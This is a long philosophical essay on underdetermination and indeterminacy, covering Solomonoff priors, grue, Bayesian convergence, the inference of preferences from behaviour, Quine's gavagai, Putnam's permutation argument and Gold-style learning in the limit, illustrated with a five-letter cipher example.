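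Another source of priors is explanation. *Inference to the best explanation* means believing the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. Norton's question about the claim that God made the earth in 4004 BCE, complete with fossils, is again relevant here. He asks what in the fossil record supports 4004 BCE over 8008 BCE or last Tuesday. Geologists use the details of the record to date each era, while a creationist has to borrow those details from geology and then deny the history behind them. In terms of priors, there is a version of the creation story for every possible date, and all the versions fit the fossils equally well, so they have to share the story's probability. A creationist can give 4004 BCE a larger share because of scripture, but the fossils still don't favor that date.

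### Rivals that may be the same theory

Norton also doubts that the standard examples of tied theories are examples of rivals. A proof that two theories have the same observational consequences needs a manageable description of those consequences. That description will almost always use the theories' own central concepts, since the purpose of those concepts is to organise the observations. A proof short enough for a journal article is therefore likely to work only if the two theories have very similar structures. Either each theory translates completely into the other, or one has an extra part that plays no role in its predictions. In both cases, Norton argues, we can't rule out that they are two versions of one theory.

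In the 1920s physicists had two forms of quantum mechanics, one using matrices and the other waves, and soon showed that each converts into the other. Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the ether predicts the same slowed clocks and shortened rods as Einstein's special relativity, but adds a state of absolute rest that no experiment could identify. Most physicists dropped absolute rest, as they had dropped Newton's absolute velocity.

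Norton grants that nothing forces this conclusion on anyone, and Lorentz kept insisting that his ether was real. The philosopher of physics John Earman raised harder cases, pointing out that general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that even an immortal observer could not tell apart. Norton finds such examples too contrived to reveal much about evidence in real science, although he is less sure how to analyse them. His argument is a good reason to distrust sweeping claims about ties in physics, but it doesn't help with WNAJW. It takes one line to show that RIVER and ARENA both fit the letters, yet they are plainly not two versions of the same message.

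### Simplicity as the length of a program

People often prefer the simpler of two hypotheses when they have no other evidence. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, turned this preference into a formula. It uses a computer that can run any program, with the program's bits chosen by coin flips. The prior probability of a string of digits is the probability that the computer's output begins with that string. A particular program of *n* bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ of being chosen, so each extra bit halves its contribution to the prior. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*.

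Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a sequence that begins with ten zeros. In the programming language Python, two short lines print zeros for ever. A program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones needs a counter and several more lines. If it is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the shorter program's prior probability. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* presents Solomonoff's method as combining Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation consistent with the data, with Epicurus's principle of keeping all the consistent explanations.

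This prior limits how much worse a forecaster's predictions can be than those of any hypothesis it includes. Suppose a forecaster gives each possible next digit a probability, and the penalty is −log₂ of the probability given to the digit that appears. A fifty-fifty forecast has a penalty of one bit. If the forecaster averages over many hypotheses and gives one of them, *h*, a prior weight of *w*, the averaged probability of any sequence is at least *w* times its probability under *h*. The forecaster's total penalty therefore exceeds that of *h* by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits, however long the sequence. If the true hypothesis started with a weight of one in a million, the total extra penalty is at most about 20 bits.

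But Sterkenburg points out that it isn't clear what simplicity contributes to this success. The proof requires only that every hypothesis has some positive weight. A prior that favoured complicated hypotheses would have a guarantee of the same form, with a smaller bound for the hypotheses it favoured. The guarantee also covers only prediction. Two readings that give the same probabilities to all the data receive the same penalty, so someone can forecast as well as possible without learning which is true.

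### Grue and the choice of language

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that simplicity is hard to pin down. In his example, an object is *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the two statements differ on the color of emeralds first examined after that date.

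Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words one starts with. If we start with "green" and "blue", "grue" seems more complicated because its definition mentions a date. Let *bleen* apply to blue things examined before that date and to green things otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as applying to grue things examined before the date and to bleen things otherwise, and would think "green" was the complicated word.

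Computer languages have the same problem. Neth explains that the program for endless zeros is shorter than the program for zeros followed by ones on one universal machine, but longer on another. The usual defence is the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal languages, there is a constant *c* such that the shortest programs for any string differ in length by at most *c* bits. This is because a program in one language will run in the other if preceded by an interpreter, whose length doesn't depend on the string.

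A fixed constant hardly matters for very long strings but can matter enormously in a choice between two short readings. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* counts a constant of 100 as reasonable, and maybe even 2³⁰. A difference of 100 bits changes a prior by a factor of about 10³⁰. Sterkenburg adds that if the languages are chosen after the string, the difference between the two complexities "can be literally anything".

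Defenders reply that the effect of the choice of language disappears as data accumulate. Neth accepts that, with probability 1, any two Solomonoff priors eventually converge on the same predictions. But no algorithm can compute a Solomonoff prior, so anyone using one has to approximate it, and the approximations needn't converge. In 1963 Hilary Putnam showed how to construct, for any computable prior, a computable sequence that the prior never comes to predict. Each digit is the one to which the prior assigns the lower probability, given the digits before it. Different approximations can fail on different sequences, and shared evidence may even drive two of them towards complete disagreement.

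The reply fails for tied readings even without Neth's argument. Evidence that is equally probable under both readings never changes their odds, so any advantage that RIVER gets from the choice of language is permanent.

Norton gives a more modest account of simplicity that avoids these problems. He thinks that preferring simple hypotheses is a rough way of using background facts about the case. On this account, people expect emeralds to stay green because of what they know about minerals, not because the word "green" is short. A sceptic can still ask why minerals should keep behaving as they have, but Norton notes that this is Hume's problem of induction, which affects every prediction equally. If he is right, an appeal to simplicity is only as strong as the facts it relies on, and it is better to state those facts.

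### Explanations that nobody has considered

Bas van Fraassen objected that inference to the best explanation can only rank the explanations people have thought of, and the best of these may be the best of a bad lot. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill similarly wrote that besides two conflicting hypotheses that both account for the phenomena, there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

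A Bayesian can set aside some probability for "none of the above". If the colleague reserves 0.3 for this, RIVER falls from 0.9 to 0.63. Updating is then difficult, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and nobody can work that out for a hypothesis that hasn't been described.

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, replies that critics should produce a rival, and scientists will then consider whether to take it seriously. That is a fair answer to someone who says only that a rival might exist, but Kyle Stanford's worry about theories nobody has thought of yet rests on the historical record. He says that at each stage of mechanics, from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to modern physics, the available evidence also strongly supported the later theories, which nobody had yet imagined. If this is typical, today's best theories probably have such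 rivals too. Stanford concedes that the history is fallible evidence for this, not proof, and several philosophers have criticised his argument.

Some caution is therefore reasonable about even a very good explanation in fundamental physics. The eavesdropper has much less reason to worry, because the list of possible keys is complete unless the sender used a different cipher or didn't write in English.

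### Being certain of success

Bayesians often defend priors by saying that enough evidence will lead almost any reasonable prior to the truth. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that the theorems behind this claim are an embarrassment because they require Bayesians to be arrogant.

Suppose an agent sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it is all zeros from some point on. No finite stretch settles the question. Belot calls the agent open-minded if, whatever it has seen, one continuation would raise its probability for "yes" to at least a half and another would lower it below a half. An opponent who can choose some of the digits can keep such an agent's opinion from ever settling by alternating between the two kinds of continuation. This works even if a friend of the agent adds any finite block of digits between the opponent's turns.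 In that sense, the sequences on which the agent fails are typical. Yet a theorem Paul Lévy proved in 1937 implies that the agent must give all those sequences together a probability of zero.

Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, quotes Brian Skyrms's reply that it makes no sense for agents to ask why they should believe that the true sequence isn't one on which they fail to converge to the truth. They already believe this, because the zero probability of such sequences is their own degree of belief. The reply is correct, but it shows only that the agents are consistent. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, proposes dropping *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without it, Bayesians can doubt that they will converge to the truth. Gong and colleagues object that the credences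 this allows can converge to certainty in a falsehood, which seems immodest. Zaffora Blando keeps the standard rules and identifies several natural classes of problem in which success is typical, although every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it isn't.

Belot's complaint does not apply to exact ties. He describes someone who watches endless tosses of a coin and wants to know both which way it is biased and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will almost certainly reveal the bias, but they give no information about the denomination, and a Bayesian admits that this part of the question may never be answered correctly. Someone who gives each denomination a probability of one in three will still do so after a million tosses. Similarly, the colleague who gives RIVER a probability of 0.9 also gives a probability of 0.1 to being wrong, however long they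 look at WNAJW.

### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study a case where simplicity doesn't decide between interpretations that fit the evidence equally well. AI researchers would like systems to infer what people want from what they do. But behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent wants by a *reward function* R, which scores each action in each situation, and skills and biases by a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π completely and can predict everything the person will do, so watching for longer can't help.

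Any reward function at all fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π. One might hope that simplicity would rule out such strange pairs, but these three are all very simple:

- The person wants nothing (every reward is 0), and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do (each action they take scores 1, and every other action 0), and the planner always picks the highest score.
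- The person wants the opposite of everything they do (each action they take scores −1, and every other action 0), and the planner always picks the lowest score.

Any pair that fits, including the true one, contains a description of π, because applying its planner to its reward function gives π. A few lines of code can turn π into any of these three pairs, so each of them is at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair that fits.

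Reversing both parts of the true pair also gives a pair that fits the behaviour. Define the reversed planner −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, and the reversed pair's description is about as long as the true one's. Suppose Anna takes an umbrella whenever rain is forecast. She may like being dry and plan well, or she may love getting wet and reliably choose the wrong way to do it. Asking her doesn't help, since her answer is also part of the behaviour that both pairs fit.

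The result assumes a "reasonable" computer language, one in which steps such as reversing a planner take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that in a contrived language the true pair could be the shortest. "About as long" also allows a difference of a few bits, each of which doubles the odds, but their argument gives no reason to expect the difference to favour the true pair over its mirror image. They also suspect that the true pair is much longer than the three simple ones, because it has to specify all of a person's biases, such as exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate or wine. They support this conjecture with mostly qualitative arguments. If it is right, a simplicity prior would favour the wrong answer.

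People nevertheless often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour, perhaps including that people usually try to get what they want. So the theorem counts against simplicity as a tie-breaker but not against priors in general. A prior that contained the right assumptions would favour the view that Anna likes being dry, though behaviour alone couldn't show that those assumptions were right.

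### Whether two people can rationally disagree

If the assumptions can't come from the evidence, two people with the same evidence might make different ones, and philosophers disagree about whether both could be rational. According to the *uniqueness thesis*, a body of evidence justifies only one attitude towards any claim. *Permissivists* deny this. Suppose two colleagues have read the same old messages from the pilot, and one gives RIVER 0.9 while the other gives it 0.6. If uniqueness is true, at least one of them is mistaken and there is a correct prior, although the thesis doesn't provide a way to find it. If permissivism is true, both may be reasoning well, and neither can treat the other's number as a sign of error. Neither view would give the colleagues a certificate, because even a uniquely rational 0.9 would be just as rational if the pilot had in fact written ARENA.

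## The view that there is no hidden fact to find

The pilot wrote either RIVER or ARENA, so a person who is 90% sure of RIVER is right or wrong about a fact. Some philosophers argue that other disputes involve no such fact. If no *possible* evidence could separate two readings, there may be no fact about which one is correct, and an agent who couldn't certify either would then have missed nothing.

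W. V. O. Quine held that when people ask what a foreign sentence really means, there is sometimes no right answer. This goes further than scepticism, since a sceptic thinks there may well be a right answer but doubts that anyone can know it.

### A rabbit runs past

Quine's best-known argument, from 1960, is about a linguist studying a language that no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "There's a rabbit". Once she has worked out the words for yes and no, she tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. The speaker says yes to a rabbit of a different colour and no to an owl. After enough trials, the linguist has good evidence that she would agree to "There's a rabbit" whenever the speaker would agree to "Gavagai". Quine thought this was an ordinary hypothesis, which could be right or wrong.

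But it doesn't follow that "gavagai" is a word for rabbits. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear still on the animal, and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. If the word applied to parts or stages, the speaker would still say yes and no on the same occasions. Pointing doesn't help either, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage.

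The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to show that "gavagai" applies to the whole animal, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, she has to know which phrase means "is the same as". If the phrase she used means "is part of the same rabbit as", someone talking about rabbit parts would also say yes. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to develop this kind of objection to indeterminacy. Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard replied that some alternative translation, perhaps a very odd one, will always fit the answers.

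### Words, sentences and theories

The rabbit example supports the *inscrutability of reference*, the claim that nothing settles which things a word stands for. The sentence as a whole is not in doubt, because "There's a rabbit" and "There are undetached rabbit parts" are true on the same occasions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, Quine thought this claim had a "trivial proof".

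The *indeterminacy of translation* concerns whole sentences. Quine suggested that two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers say, or would say in any circumstances, yet translate the same sentence in ways that aren't even roughly equivalent. One translation might be true and the other false. He had no real example, since producing one would mean translating an entire language twice. In late work he called the claim a "conjecture".

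Quine tried to support this view with ordinary underdetermination. Suppose that theories A and B make the same predictions but conflict about things nobody can observe. Two linguists translate the work of a foreign physicist. They agree about her reports of observations, but one translates the rest so that she believes A, and the other so that she believes B. Both linguists accept A themselves, so they agree about nature. Quine argued that all the facts about nature still leave open which theory the physicist holds, and concluded that there is no fact about which one she holds.

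The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a weakness in this argument. A good translation has to preserve both the links between sentences and observations and the links among sentences, such as which ones a speaker treats as reasons for accepting others. It isn't clear that two conflicting translations could both do this.

### Chomsky's complaint

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that Quine had found only ordinary underdetermination. Every interesting theory goes beyond its data, he argued, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because it remains open even after physicists have chosen a theory and treat it as settling the facts about nature. Peterson (1984), in *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination*, describes the Quinean position as the view that facts make scientific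 claims true or false, whether or not anyone can know them, but that there are no such facts for these questions of meaning.

That states the difference clearly but doesn't argue for it. Quine also needs the premise that meaning depends only on how people are disposed to speak and behave. Scientists in other fields accept facts that their observations support but don't guarantee, and facts about a speaker's brain might similarly settle what the speaker means. Quine granted that a bilingual person may have a particular way of matching sentences between the two languages somewhere in her nerves, but he pointed out that another bilingual could match them differently while speaking each language in exactly the same way. This shows that speech doesn't determine the matching, though something else still might.

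Quine's conclusion is also hard to accept when applied to oneself. If it holds for foreign speakers, it holds for English speakers too. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock have objected that people would then lack their usual authority about what they mean. Colin McGinn prefers the view that the facts about meaning are determinate but out of reach. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, finds no good argument on either side and guesses that there is little indeterminacy.

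Quine judged communication by how smoothly it goes, but Bostrom gives an example that shows why smoothness can't be the test of a correct translation. In his example, a program translates German perfectly, except that it puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. The program would be extremely useful, since anyone could delete the extra words, but its translation of every true sentence would be false.

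### Changing what every word refers to

The inscrutability of reference doesn't depend on the rabbit example or on an unknown language. Suppose a world contains only a cat, a dog and a goldfish, and a language has three names and three predicates. We can reassign what every word refers to or applies to by replacing the cat with the dog, the dog with the goldfish, and the goldfish with the cat. A one-to-one rearrangement like this is a *permutation*.

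| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Reassigned interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tom" | the cat | the dog |
| "Rex" | the dog | the goldfish |
| "Flo" | the goldfish | the cat |
| "is a cat" | the cat | the dog |
| "is furry" | the cat and the dog | the dog and the goldfish |
| "chases" | the dog to the cat | the goldfish to the dog |

"Tom is a cat" was true because "Tom" named the cat. It is still true, because "Tom" now names the dog and "is a cat" now applies to the dog. "Flo is furry" was false and still is, since "Flo" names the cat and "is furry" applies only to the dog and the goldfish. "Rex chases Tom" remains true. (The goldfish doesn't chase the dog. The word "chases" now stands for a different relation.)

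To see that this always works, let *r*(*a*) be the thing that a name *a* refers to, *E*(*F*) the set of things that a predicate *F* applies to, and π the permutation.

1. On the ordinary interpretation, "*a* is *F*" is true exactly when *r*(*a*) is in *E*(*F*).
2. On the reassigned interpretation, it is true exactly when π(*r*(*a*)) is in the set that π produces from *E*(*F*).
3. Because π never sends two things to the same place, these two conditions always hold or fail together. The same reasoning applied to pairs covers "chases".
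4. The truth of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, so those sentences don't change either.
5. Because π also reaches every object, sentences about "everything" or "something" keep their truth values too.

Every name and predicate now refers to something different, but the same sentences are true. Donald Davidson, Quine's student, gave a larger example. If "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, then "Rome is a city in Italy" is true under the same conditions as before. Asking speakers which place they mean doesn't help, because we can reinterpret their answers by the same rule.

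### Putnam's argument against realism

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam turned this into an argument about truth in general, directed against *metaphysical realism*, the view that the world is as it is regardless of what anyone thinks about it. On this view, even an ideal theory, one that passes every test anyone could run, might be false.

Putnam replied that such a theory always has an interpretation that makes it true. An ideal theory is at least consistent. By the completeness theorem, any consistent theory in the standard formal language has a *model*, meaning a collection of objects and an assignment of words to them that makes all the theory's sentences true. If the model and the world are both infinite, the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem lets us replace the model with one the same size as the world. Pairing the new model's objects one-to-one with the world's objects then gives the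 theory's words references in the world and makes the theory true of it. A realist who still thinks the theory might be false has to explain why this isn't the right interpretation.

The natural answer is that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause people to use the word. Putnam replied that "causes" also needs interpretation, so a sentence about causation is just more theory. "We interpret our languages, or nothing does," he wrote. According to PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument*, he regarded the idea that "cat" might really refer to cherries as an absurd consequence of realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) presents the argument as a dilemma in which the realist must accept either that an ideal theory could be false or that words like "cat" are massively indeterminate, both of which Putnam considered absurd.

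If Putnam is right, an ideal theory, one that passes every possible test, can't be false, so there is no further truth to certify. RIVER and ARENA don't meet that standard. They pass only every check that an eavesdropper can run on five letters, and one of them is false.

A realist can also reply that the causal connection itself fixes reference, whether or not anyone has a word for that connection. Cats were causing people to say "cat" long before anyone had a theory of causation. This is a strong reply to the claim that causation is just more theory. But cats, parts of cats and stages of cats all help cause people to say "cat", so the realist still has to explain which of them the word refers to.

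### Charity and natural meanings

Davidson asked how an interpreter could begin to understand a speaker while knowing only which sentences the speaker holds true, and not what the sentences mean or what the speaker believes. Someone who says "Es regnet" might mean that it is raining and be right, or might mean that it is snowing and be mistaken about the weather. Davidson's *principle of charity* tells the interpreter to make the speaker as intelligible as possible, usually by assuming that the speaker is rational and has fairly ordinary beliefs. If people regularly say "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

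Charity rules out many perverse interpretations, but it can't rule out a permutation, which leaves the speaker right about exactly the same sentences. It can also leave the interpreter with a choice about how to interpret whole sentences. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". The interpreter can take "blue" to mean green and count the speaker right, or take it to mean blue and count the speaker wrong. Davidson thought that either choice was acceptable if the interpreter adjusted the rest of the interpretation to match.

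He compared the rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which record the same temperatures in different ways, rather than concluding that there are no facts about meaning. The comparison works well for the Rome example, because the two interpretations agree about the truth of every sentence. It works less well for the emerald example, since one interpretation attributes a false belief and the other doesn't.

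David Lewis, another American philosopher, added more conditions. For example, an interpretation should attribute beliefs and desires that make sense of what the speaker does, and it should build the meanings of sentences simply from their parts. In 1975 he still doubted that any method could objectively settle whether "gavagai" applied to rabbits or to stages of rabbits. Later, in response to Putnam, he argued that some meanings are more *eligible* than others because they pick out natural properties, which are shared by things that are objectively alike. In the small world above, the cat and the dog are alike in having fur, while the dog and the goldfish are less alike. "Is furry" is therefore more likely to mean furry than to have its reassigned meaning. For the same reason, "green" means green and not grue. Lewis took naturalness to be a basic fact about the world that doesn't depend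 on which words people grew up with.

If he is right, there can be a fact about what a word means even when no behaviour reveals it. But an interpreter who chooses green over grue for this reason is assuming that people usually mean natural things. This assumption works like a prior. It may be a very good one, but it would favour green just as strongly if the speaker meant grue.

### Newton's missing velocity

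Newton believed that space is a fixed background and that the universe as a whole is at rest in it. Suppose that everything in the universe had the same extra velocity, say 100 metres per second in one direction. Two bodies that would have moved in that direction at 3 and 5 metres per second would move at 103 and 105 instead, and their velocities would still differ by 2. If the extra velocity is constant, the distances between bodies at every moment, and the bodies' accelerations, are the same as they would be without it. Newton's laws relate forces to accelerations, and his gravity depends on masses and distances, so every instrument would give the same readings.

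Bas van Fraassen treats each possible value of *v* as giving a separate theory. These theories conflict, so at most one is true, and no evidence could favour it. He doesn't think this is a problem for science, because on his view, *constructive empiricism*, science aims only at theories that are right about everything observable, and all of these theories can achieve that. Critics object that even believing a theory is right about everything observable is risky, since future observations could prove it wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen accepts this risk as the least that people need to take to benefit from science, and sees no reason to add to it by believing what the theory says about unobservable things.

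Many physicists and philosophers instead remove absolute velocity from the theory. Newton's physics works just as well if it specifies which bodies are accelerating and gives no body an absolute velocity. "The universe is at rest" and "the universe is moving at 100 metres per second" then describe the same situation, and absolute velocity is *surplus structure*. The same reasoning doesn't remove acceleration, because acceleration has visible effects. When a bucket of water spins, for example, the water climbs the sides.

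This raises the question of when two theories are really one, which philosophers call the question of *theoretical equivalence*. Making the same predictions can't be enough, because then a creation story in which the world was made with fossils already in the ground would be equivalent to geology. A stricter standard also requires that each theory translate into the other. Sometimes the translation is trivial. Quine pointed out that respelling one technical term throughout a theory produces a different set of sentences with the same predictions. The versions of Newton's physics also translate easily, by adding or subtracting *v*. A believer in absolute space can still insist that the translation leaves something out, just as Lorentz went on believing in his ether. The best reason to remove absolute velocity is that nothing else in the theory depends on its value.

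### What else would have been different?

This suggests a test for other cases, which is to ask what else would have been different if the other reading had been true, including things that nobody will ever observe. If the pilot had written ARENA with key 22, the pilot would have had a different word in mind and would have set the cipher differently. Someone looking over the pilot's shoulder could have seen this. The difference would have existed even if the pilot had burned the notes and died the next day. A one-time pad is a cipher that can leave every message of the right length possible, but the sender still chose one message.

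The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he drank the hemlock. All the evidence has probably gone, but a sneeze would have disturbed the air in his cell, so the example passes the test. The British philosopher Michael Dummett questioned whether people can even grasp what it would be for such a sentence to be true. His position is much more radical, and WNAJW isn't an example of the problem, because the pilot knows what the message was.

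Absolute velocity fails the test, since changing it changes nothing else. The permutation of "Tom", "Rex" and "Flo" also fails, unless Lewis is right that naturalness helps fix meaning. Quine's conjecture about whole sentences is harder to classify, because people disagree about whether a difference in the brain would count. Anna takes an umbrella whenever rain is forecast, and her attitude to getting wet probably passes. If she secretly loved getting wet, she would behave the same way but would presumably feel differently about staying dry.

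The test can't prove that a fact doesn't exist. Someone who believes in absolute space can reply that the velocity itself would have been different, and that this difference is enough. But when a reading fails the test, an agent can choose whichever description is convenient without getting anything else wrong. By contrast, an eavesdropper who chose between RIVER and ARENA for convenience could easily send someone to the wrong place.

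Quine's puzzle remains after the eavesdropper recovers the right word. One could still ask whether the pilot's "river" refers to rivers or, under some permutation, to something else. But the same question arises for "arena", and it doesn't affect which five letters the pilot wrote.

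## The view that inquiry reaches the truth without being able to announce it

Rereading the ciphertext WNAJW will never show whether the pilot wrote RIVER or ARENA. Many other inquirers can get new evidence. An ornithologist can look at another raven, and a child learning a language keeps hearing new sentences. Learning theorists study inquirers who receive evidence without end, and ask whether such inquirers can settle on the right answer even if they can never tell that they have.

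The theory grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold in the 1960s. Putnam imagined a machine that answers a question with "yes" or "no" and may change its answer any finite number of times, and only its last answer counts. Suppose the question is whether a computer program will ever halt. The machine prints "no", starts running the program, and prints "yes" if the program halts. Its last answer is always right, but if the program runs for ever, nobody watching can tell that the "no" is final.

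Gold applied the same idea to languages, which he treated as sets of sentences. Johnson (2004) sets out the model in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. The learner has a collection of possible languages, one of which is the target. It sees an endless sequence of sentences from the target, which includes every sentence of the target, in any order and with any repeats. After each sentence it guesses a language. The learner *identifies* the target *in the limit* if, from some point on, it always guesses the target. A collection is learnable if a single learner can do this for every language in it, whatever order the sentences come in.

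### Guessing the largest number so far

Let the "sentences" be whole numbers, and let the possible languages be L(n) = {0, 1, …, n}, so that L(3) contains 0, 1, 2 and 3. The learner sees only members of the target language, and always guesses that the largest number so far is the largest in the language. If the sequence begins 2, 0, 5, 1, 5, 3, its guesses are L(2), L(2), L(5), L(5), L(5), L(5). If the target is L(5), the learner has been right since the third number and will stay right. The rule works for every L(n), because n must appear eventually and nothing larger will. The learner changes its guess at most n times.

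However, this process does not certify L(5) at any stage. The same six numbers could begin a sequence for L(6), L(7) or any larger language, so all of these are still admissible. A procedure that certified L(5) now would also certify it, wrongly, if the target were L(6) and the next number were 6. Waiting doesn't help, because a sequence for L(6) can repeat smaller numbers a million times before the 6 appears.

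*Finite identification* is a stricter standard. It requires the learner to give one answer that is guaranteed to be right, and then stop. No learner can finitely identify these languages from members alone. But suppose the learner has seen 5 and is also told that 6 is not a member. The presence of 5 rules out every language smaller than L(5), and the absence of 6 rules out every larger one, so the learner can answer L(5) and stop. In general, the learner can stop once it knows that some number m is a member and m + 1 is not.

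*On the Complexity of Conclusive Update* (2013) credits the exact condition for finite identification to Mukouchi and to Lange and Zeugmann, who published it in 1992. Each language needs a *definite finite tell-tale*, a finite set of its members that no other language in the collection contains. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) gives a proof. If every language has such a set, the learner can wait until one of the sets has appeared and then name its language. Conversely, suppose a learner that is never wrong has just named a language. If another language also contained all the data seen so far, the same data could have begun a sequence for that language, and the answer would have been wrong. So the data form a definite finite tell-tale for the named language.

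Each of the languages {0, 1}, {0, 2}, {0, 3} and so on has a definite finite tell-tale, because observing a 7, for example, rules out every language except {0, 7}. L(5) has no definite finite tell-tale, because L(6) contains every element of L(5).

### One language too many

Now add the set of all whole numbers, N, to the candidates. If the target is N, the largest-number rule changes its guess for ever. One might try guessing N at first, and switching to L(m) only after a thousand numbers in a row have failed to exceed m. This works for every L(n), but it fails on a sequence for N that repeats each number two thousand times before moving to the next. Gold proved that every other rule fails too. Adapted to this example, Johnson's version of the proof runs as follows:

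1. Show the learner 0 again and again until it guesses L(0). It must do so at some point, or it would fail when the target is L(0).
2. Then show it 1 again and again until it guesses L(1). It must do so, because zeros followed by endless ones are a proper sequence for L(1).
3. Continue with 2, 3 and so on.
4. The whole sequence contains every number, so it is a sequence for N. But the learner has guessed L(0), L(1), L(2) and so on without end, so it never settles on N.

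The proof of this theorem applies to every learner, however biased, and does not depend on the internal structure of the languages. Johnson complains that cognitive scientists have often misread it. Some thought it showed that languages with complicated grammars are hard to learn, and others thought it applied only to learners without biases. The trouble with N comes from its relation to the other candidates. An infinite collection of languages with no sentences in common is trivially learnable, because the first sentence identifies the language.

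In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin found exactly which collections a learner can identify from members alone. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, state her condition for any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be numbered first, second, third and so on. Every language must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its members such that no smaller language inside it also contains the set. The set {5} is a tell-tale for L(5), because none of L(0) to L(4) contains 5. N has no tell-tale. If m is the largest number in a finite set, then L(m) contains the whole set and is smaller than N. (Angluin's theorem is among the results that Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, have put into the proof-checking language Lean.)

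A learner who sees only members of the target language risks guessing too large a language, because no member of the target can contradict that guess. A tell-tale removes this risk. Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) explain in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* that once the tell-tale for a guess has appeared, the target can't be a smaller language inside the guess. So if the guess is wrong, the target has a member outside it, which will eventually appear and let the learner correct itself. An ordinary tell-tale makes a guess correctable but doesn't certify it. For example, seeing 5 makes it safe to guess L(5), but the target may still be L(6).

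Gold also showed that the difficulty disappears if the learner eventually sees every possible sentence labelled as a member or non-member of the target. The learner can then identify any countable collection in the limit by naming the first language on its list that agrees with all the labels so far. With N among the candidates, the learner can guess N until it sees a non-member. If the target is L(5), the learner can stop as soon as it has seen 5 labelled as a member and 6 as a non-member. If the target is N, the learner is right from the start but can never stop and be certain, because the next number might be the first non-member.

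### What finite evidence can exclude

*The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly 2017) gives a general account of which hypotheses an inquirer can establish. A hypothesis is *verifiable* if some method never wrongly accepts it and, whenever it is true, eventually accepts it for good. Such a method exists exactly when, if the hypothesis is true, finite evidence will eventually rule out every possibility in which it is false. A hypothesis is *refutable* if its denial is verifiable, and *decidable* if it is both verifiable and refutable. For example, "this program will halt" is verifiable, while "this program will never halt" is refutable but not verifiable.

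The number example contains hypotheses of several kinds. Here the learner sees only members, and N is one of the candidates.

| Hypothesis | If it is true, can finite evidence show this? | If it is false, can finite evidence show this? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 is a member | Yes, when 5 appears | No | Verifiable |
| Nothing above 5 is a member | No | Yes, when a larger number appears | Refutable |
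| The language is L(5) | No | Only if it has a member above 5 | Decidable in the limit |
| The language is N | No | No | Not verifiable even in the limit |

A method verifies a hypothesis *in the limit* if it eventually settles on the hypothesis if and only if the hypothesis is true, even if it makes mistakes on the way. Genin and Kelly's theorem implies that this is possible exactly when the hypothesis amounts to a countable list of alternatives, each combining a verifiable claim with a refutable one. "The language is L(5)" needs only one alternative, which combines the verifiable claim that 5 is a member with the refutable claim that no larger number is. The learner waits for 5 to appear and then believes L(5) unless a larger number appears.

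"The language is N" can't be divided into a verifiable claim and a refutable one. If a verifiable claim is true of N, finitely many numbers are enough to establish it, and some L(m) contains all of those numbers, so the claim is true of that L(m) too. If a refutable claim is true of N, it is true of every L(m), because any numbers that could refute it for L(m) are also in N. So any combination of the two that fits N also fits some L(m). Angluin's condition requires this division to be possible for each language in a collection. The verifiable part is "everything in the tell-tale is a member", and the refutable part is "nothing outside the language is a member".

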